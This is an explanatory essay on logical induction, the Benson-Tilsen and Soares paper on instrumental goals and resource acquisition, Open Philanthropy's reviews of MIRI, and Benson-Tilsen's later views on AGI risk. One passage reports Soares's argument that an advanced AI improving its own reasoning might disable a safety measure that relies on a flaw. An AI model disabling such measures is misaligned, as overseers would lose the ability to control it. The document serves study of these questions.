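Some sequences mix true and false sentences in patterns that no fast method can predict. One example uses the digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. If no polynomial-time method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of "this digit is a 7" converges to 10 cents. If the price kept returning to 8 cents, a trader could profit by buying at those times, because about one share in ten would pay $1. The prices of the ten possible digits also converge to a total of $1, long before anyone can compute the digit.

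Each sentence's price converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor combines this coherence with the statistical guessing of the Benford test algorithm, which did not guarantee coherence.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its own future beliefs. Roughly, conditional on its later assigning φ a probability above 95%, it now assigns φ a probability of at least about 95%. This theorem also uses a gradual threshold, so that the reasoner can still disagree with its future beliefs about sentences like χ.

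### The seventeen desiderata

"Logical Induction" lists 17 desiderata, properties that earlier writers wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two of them: a program must be able to compute the probabilities (number 1), and nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice (number 12). Numbers 2 to 11, which include coherence, calibration and self-trust, follow from the criterion.

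Garrabrant and colleagues take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. The evidence is fairly strong, since others had proposed many of these properties for separate reasons. The evidence is weaker for properties the algorithm has only in the long run, and they acknowledge "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm meets some of them.

Number 13, from the logician Haim Gaifman, requires a reasoner to approach certainty in a statement of the form "for every x, …" as it sees more and more cases confirmed. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic does not do this. One counterexample is the statement that no proof from the Peano axioms leads to a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, they prove each case of it, for proofs of one symbol, two symbols and so on. But Gödel showed that they cannot prove the general statement, and a logical inductor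 never approaches certainty in a statement its axioms neither prove nor refute.

This is because a trader could exploit such certainty. Suppose the price of "the axioms are inconsistent" fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, a third below 12.5 cents and so on. It would never spend more than a dollar in total, but its number of shares would grow without limit. If the axioms are consistent, they never refute the sentence, so there are always plausible worlds in which every share is worth $1.

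A better algorithm would not remove the conflict, because no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also meet number 13. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel explain a closely related obstacle in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026). They consider probabilities that give every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and satisfy a general form of Gaifman's condition. If a formula of arithmetic could define these probabilities, it could also define truth, since the true sentences would be exactly those with probability 1. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can do this.

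Mercier and colleagues then base the probabilities on what the axioms prove instead. This makes them definable in arithmetic, but still not computable. Logical induction is compatible with that result because a program can compute the prices for any given day, but not the limits they approach.

Number 14 is that the algorithm should be efficient enough to use, and number 15 is that it should be able to direct its effort at the questions that matter for a decision. The algorithm doesn't meet the first because MarketMaker searches by brute force and TradingFirm runs an ever longer list of traders. It doesn't meet the second because users can't make it concentrate on a particular question, such as the 10^100th digit of pi.

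Garrabrant and colleagues call the last two cases unclear. Number 16 is the ability to give sensible answers about impossible suppositions. Number 17 is the requirement that old evidence support a new theory that explains it, as the known oddities of Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's theory of gravity. Logical inductors get better at finding patterns in old data, but they do so by trying every possible trader, which explains little about how to invent a good theory.

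### How much the guarantees are worth

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds" and are not meant for practical use. The algorithm could be made faster, for example by considering only linear-time traders, but it would then detect fewer patterns.

For every logical inductor whose axioms can describe computer programs, no program can take any provable sentence φ and any ε and compute a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. Such a program could be used to decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable, which no program can do in general. One would run the deductive process in search of a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller ε, whether the price is ever at or below 1 − ε after the computed day. The search would eventually find a proof if the sentence were provable, and the check would eventually find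 such a price if it were not, because the limiting price of an unprovable sentence is below $1.

The criterion also does not constrain the prices on any particular day. If someone set every price to zero on day 23, the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit from one bad day. This limit matters more than the slow runtime, because even with a very fast computer, a user would have no general way to tell whether the prices for a given kind of question had become reliable.

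Logical induction also has difficulty with impossible suppositions. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Now that the theorem has been proved, any conclusion can be derived from its being false. A logical inductor's probability for such a supposition goes to zero, so a probability conditional on it becomes a ratio of two numbers that both approach zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee that this ratio is reasonable. This matters for decision-making, since an agent that can work out from its own code that it will take a $10 bill still has to assess what would have happened if it had taken the $5 bill.

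Even when the prices are good, it can be hard to see why they changed. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes the updating mechanism as "not very transparent". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs.

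### From beliefs to decisions

An agent could try to use a logical inductor's probabilities to maximise expected utility. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that this fails, as Garrabrant pointed out in 2017, because the agent has to evaluate actions it does not take. Choosing at random some of the time would help, because the agent would then try every action, but they do not think a theory of rationality should require it. Their own theory uses only the rewards the agent actually receives.

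In this theory, an agent faces an endless series of choices with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each with a recommended option and a promised reward. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. If a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's estimates, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promised rewards by a total that keeps growing.

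Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a known reward x and a reward equal to the binary digit of pi at position 2ᵗ. One hypothesis always recommends the known reward and promises x, which is exactly what the agent receives. Another recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the digits are unpredictable, the average reward exceeds that promise. The agent therefore cannot keep rejecting either hypothesis, and its estimates must rise to about x or 1/2, whichever is larger. Its rewards have to match those estimates, so it learns to take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the known reward when x is above 1/2.

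An auction replaces the market. The hypothesis with the highest bid decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses cannot bid more than they own, but each receives small allowances that let it bid again after losses. The agent's computing time exceeds that of its hypotheses only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, no such agent can run within its hypotheses' time limit.

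The theory also handles choices whose payoffs depend on predictions of the agent. In one example, the first option pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was going to choose and would then prefer the other. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to choose the first option almost every time.

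This is progress on decisions, but it gives up much of what logical induction provides. The agent does not assign probabilities to every sentence, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would restore coherence. The guarantees still apply only in the long run, and the agent considers only the current round's reward. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but the theorem allows many other outcomes.

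Programs that can read each other's code raise similar questions. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that versions with limited time either find a proof or don't, and presents logical induction as one way to assign a probability before a proof is found.

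## The approach behind the papers and how it was later judged

In both papers, Benson-Tilsen and his co-authors deliberately defined an ideal agent that no one could use as a program. The agent that gathers resources already knows the outcome of every plan, and a logical inductor is far too slow. The researchers proved what each agent would do, then asked which of their assumptions a real system would break.

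### Reasons for studying ideal agents

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) explained to outside reviewers that MIRI's researchers imagine trying to design a safe AI in theory, for example with a computer the size of Jupiter, and look for obstacles they could not overcome even in principle. Faster hardware will not remove these obstacles, because the researchers still lack an understanding of the problem.

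In a question session in October 2016, MIRI's staff explained that they might use proofs to rule out flawed proposals, and that the main difficulty was working out what properties a safe system should have (MIRI, 2016). Their aim was not to prove that a particular AI system is safe.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their model because much of the disagreement about what a powerful AI would do to humanity came from unstated assumptions. In a formal model, these assumptions have to appear as premises, so someone who expects the agent to leave people alone must say which premise is false. The later debate suggests that this approach worked. Tarsney could object to the model's separate regions, and Thorstad to where its weights come from, because the model made both explicit.

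Garrabrant and colleagues justify "Logical Induction" by comparing it with a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's ideal predictor assigns weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. It first gives simpler hypotheses more weight, then shifts weight towards those that predict well. No computer can run it, but the ensemble methods common in machine learning have a similar design. They combine the forecasts of many models and give accurate models more influence.

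Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will lead to practical methods in the same way. The design would differ in that a trader only has to find a mistake in the combined forecast, not make forecasts of its own. For example, it can notice that a sentence and its double negation have different prices without knowing what the sentence means.

The resemblance to ensemble methods is weak support, since engineers might have found those methods without Solomonoff. Garrabrant and colleagues also give a stronger example, auto-encoding variational Bayes, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013. It trains neural networks to approximate a Bayesian calculation that takes too much computation to do exactly. Researchers know what the exact calculation is, so they can study how the approximation differs from it. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that a similar link to an ideal would make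 it easier to build reliable systems that reason about computer programs, or about their own beliefs and their effects on the world.

### How the two papers connect

Benson-Tilsen and Soares end their paper by asking for two extensions of their model. One is a version for bounded agents, which have limited time and computing power. A bounded agent might have instrumental goals like getting more computing power, answering hard mathematical questions or becoming more rational. The all-knowing agent in their model has no use for these, because it already knows the best plan.

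Benson-Tilsen and Soares also wanted a version of their model for embedded agents, which are part of the world they act on. The agent in their model stands outside its world, which makes self-improvement as awkward to represent as self-preservation. A modeller could represent computing power by letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources, but they considered such fixes somewhat ad hoc. An embedded version might also deal better with rivals of similar power.

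"Logical Induction" provides part of what a bounded agent needs, a way to form beliefs that improve with thinking time, including beliefs about its own probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that some of the statements the reasoner considers could describe the bits in a webcam image, so it could learn about arithmetic and the physical world together.

But a logical inductor does not act or choose what to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program with limited resources that consults a partly trained logical inductor to find out which facts are relevant to a question. The program would sometimes decide that the best use of its time was to train the inductor further. They call these ideas "purely speculative". Extending the resource theorems to bounded agents would still require a rule for choosing actions and a way of valuing computing time.

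There is no sign that Garrabrant and colleagues wrote their paper in response to these requests. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had suggested other starting points for embedded agents, including reflective oracles. Fallenstein and Taylor were using these idealised devices to study agents that reason about each other.

Soares did connect the two subjects in his reply to the reviewers. An advanced AI has a reason to correct flaws in its own reasoning, because better reasoning helps with most goals. If a safety measure works only because of such a flaw, the system may therefore disable the measure by correcting the flaw. Soares cited the instrumental goals paper for this point, but his main reason for studying ideal reasoning was that he thought people could hardly guarantee the safety of a smarter-than-human system without a solid understanding of how it reasons.

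### Benson-Tilsen's own views in 2016

The two papers are weak evidence of what Benson-Tilsen believed, because he had co-authors on both and the central ideas came from Fallenstein and Garrabrant. Neither paper gives a date for advanced AI. Benson-Tilsen and Soares refer only to the long term and to "hurdles that predictably lie ahead", which is compatible with almost any forecast.

A comment Benson-Tilsen made in MIRI's question session in October 2016 is better evidence. Someone asked what would make the staff give up on the organisation. He replied that MIRI did research on safe, highly capable AI that universities and companies would not do by default, helped steer them towards such work, and produced strategic knowledge about reducing the risk. He thought its strengths at the time were the research and the strategic knowledge.

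He would give up on MIRI if its research were not strong and its influence on others were no greater than it was then. He would see MIRI as much less crucial if universities and companies were already doing all the important safety research. He would probably do something different if steering others looked too difficult, MIRI's research was too slow, and he expected "game-changing AI" soon enough.

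He thought the research was worthwhile and that its value depended partly on how much time was left. He did not say how much time he expected or how likely he thought MIRI was to succeed.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews and grants

A few weeks earlier, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had published a much less favourable assessment. MIRI had submitted five results from 2015 and 2016 for review, including logical induction, which was still unpublished, but not the instrumental goals paper. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

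Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. With some exceptions, the reviewers found the results nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

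Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but it still gave $500,000 for one year, partly because it doubted its own assessment. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about the work. Open Philanthropy also valued having researchers with an unusual approach, and wanted to recognise that MIRI had explained the alignment problem early and in detail.

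In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. It disagreed mainly about two papers that led to logical induction, neither of them by Benson-Tilsen. "Inductive Coherence" gives a method that respects logical relations between statements, for example by never giving two incompatible statements probabilities that add up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gives a method that learns statistical patterns. Soares agreed that neither was especially compelling alone, but he found it interesting that the simple ways of achieving the two aims seemed incompatible and that attempts to combine them had produced logical induction.

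This is a good answer for logical induction. Only Christiano and Dewey had reviewed that result, after seeing it presented in person, so the outside reviewers had judged the preliminary steps without seeing the result they led to. It is a weaker answer to the advisers' doubts about whether the whole subject matters for safety.

MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the work, but donors have no easy way to tell whether it is good.

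In October 2017, a year after "Logical Induction" appeared, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributes the grant largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

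Open Philanthropy raised its funding from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, although its opinion of the approach had not changed as much. It was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' views, and had become more confident only that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It gave another $2.65 million in 2019, when its view of the basic arguments for and against was much the same.

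### Whether the theory applies to machine learning

The advisers' doubts were mainly about the kind of AI people would build. One expected future agents to rely on heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work) and to use logic only when useful. That adviser doubted that problems in the foundations of logic would matter to such agents.

The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, rather than what happens as its computing time grows without limit. As an example of better research, the adviser cited work on Q-learning, in which a program learns how much reward to expect from its options. Q-learning tends to overestimate these rewards, and a version that researchers developed to correct the error improved the performance of modern systems.

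The same adviser pointed out that a system can miss many patterns and still be safe if it knows how uncertain it is. A system with excellent long-run guarantees can be dangerous in practice, because it can meet those guarantees while being certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. This objection also applies to logical induction, whose guarantees hold only in the long run.

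Soares agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it already offers a precise way to write claims such as "this program outputs 7". He argued that heuristics probably won't work well if they approximate a method that would fail even in its ideal form. The paradoxes of self-reference, for example, also arise in systems that don't prove theorems, so designers of any system that reasons about itself need to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable.

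His broadest argument was that choosing an action is itself a problem of logical uncertainty, because an AI has to find an action that makes the universe turn out well but cannot calculate every consequence of what it knows. This is true whether the AI learned from data or people programmed it by hand. The argument shows that such systems face the problem, but not that they need a general theory to handle it well.

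Soares mostly agreed with the adviser about research like the Q-learning example. He thought it was a good use of effort but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI.

Soares attributed most of the dispute to disagreement about how hard it is to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about whether basic research could change what kind of AI is developed first. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about safety and more optimistic about the influence of research.

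So far, events have supported the advisers' view on influence. Deep learning produced the leading systems of 2026, and agent foundations did not lead developers to a different kind of AI. The question about safety is still open. If Soares was right about safety, the lack of a good theory is a reason for concern about these systems, even though their developers built them without one.

The resource theorems are easier to apply to such systems than logical induction is. They concern any agent that maximises a goal over outcomes, however it was built, so researchers can ask how closely a trained model resembles one. To apply logical induction, someone would first have to connect the ideal to a practical method, as Kingma and Welling did for Bayesian inference. Garrabrant and colleagues called the task of building practical models with logical inductors "wide open".

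### Benson-Tilsen's later views

Benson-Tilsen no longer thinks technical alignment research is the most promising way to reduce the risk. In 2023 he wrote that nobody had good reason to think any existing idea would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) that has the right goals or accepts correction. He uses "AGI" to mean a system that could affect the world as much as humanity has, and in the same way, by figuring out how to figure things out.

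In 2026 he wrote that he regretted struggling with the alignment problem a decade earlier, around the time of the two papers, when he could have been working on ways to increase human intelligence. He did not retract the results of either paper.

He now considers pausing or banning progress towards AGI a top priority, and wants people to use the extra time to increase human intelligence so that humanity has a better chance of finding a lasting solution. He mainly supports reprogenetics, technology that would let parents influence the genomes of their future children, and has written about it for the Berkeley Genomics Project. Critics have raised the history of eugenics and the possibility that more intelligent people would also speed up AI. He accepts that reprogenetics would be almost useless against the risk from AGI if AGI arrived within 15 years.

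Some of his former colleagues reached a similar conclusion. According to a footnote quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability, but should first enhance human cognition and then leave alignment to the smarter people this produces. Their agreement is only modest evidence that they are right, because the three worked at the same organisation and probably influenced one another.

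The new strategy depends on having enough time. In 2023, Benson-Tilsen thought that researchers probably still lacked some of the ideas needed for AGI, though he did not hold this view very strongly. He argued that such ideas come slowly, often one after another, and that more computing power does little to speed them up. Some people saw nothing stopping current methods from reaching AGI. He replied that this doesn't show the methods will succeed, just as seeing no reason for a bridge to fail doesn't show that it will hold weight.

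He also argued that funders should not all act on the same forecast, even if it is correct. If they all fund only the projects that help most within ten years, projects that would help in thirty years get no money.

In 2026 he still rejected confident forecasts, such as a probability above 80% that AGI will arrive within 15 years. He argued that current models get most of their abilities from material people produced, need far more data than people do to learn, and are worse at forming good new concepts. One critic replied that models now discover new theorems and security flaws, and Benson-Tilsen answered that he had never expressed much doubt that they could. His case therefore depends on learning efficiency and new concepts, which are harder to measure than success at proving theorems. It also becomes harder to defend as models solve more problems that seem to require new ideas.

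Benson-Tilsen has remained concerned about powerful agents with the wrong goals. In 2016, he and Soares warned against building powerful, autonomous maximisers whose goals leave out much of what people value, but added that powerful AI systems are not "necessarily dangerous". By 2023 he was writing that if AGI came while alignment was unsolved, everyone would die. This claim is much stronger, but it may not reflect a change in his view, since there seems to be no early statement of how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

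There is also no early forecast by Benson-Tilsen to compare with his later ones. In 2016 he said he would probably do something different if progress was too slow and little time remained. When he did change course, it was mainly because alignment had turned out to be so hard, and he was arguing at the time that there might be more time left than many people thought.
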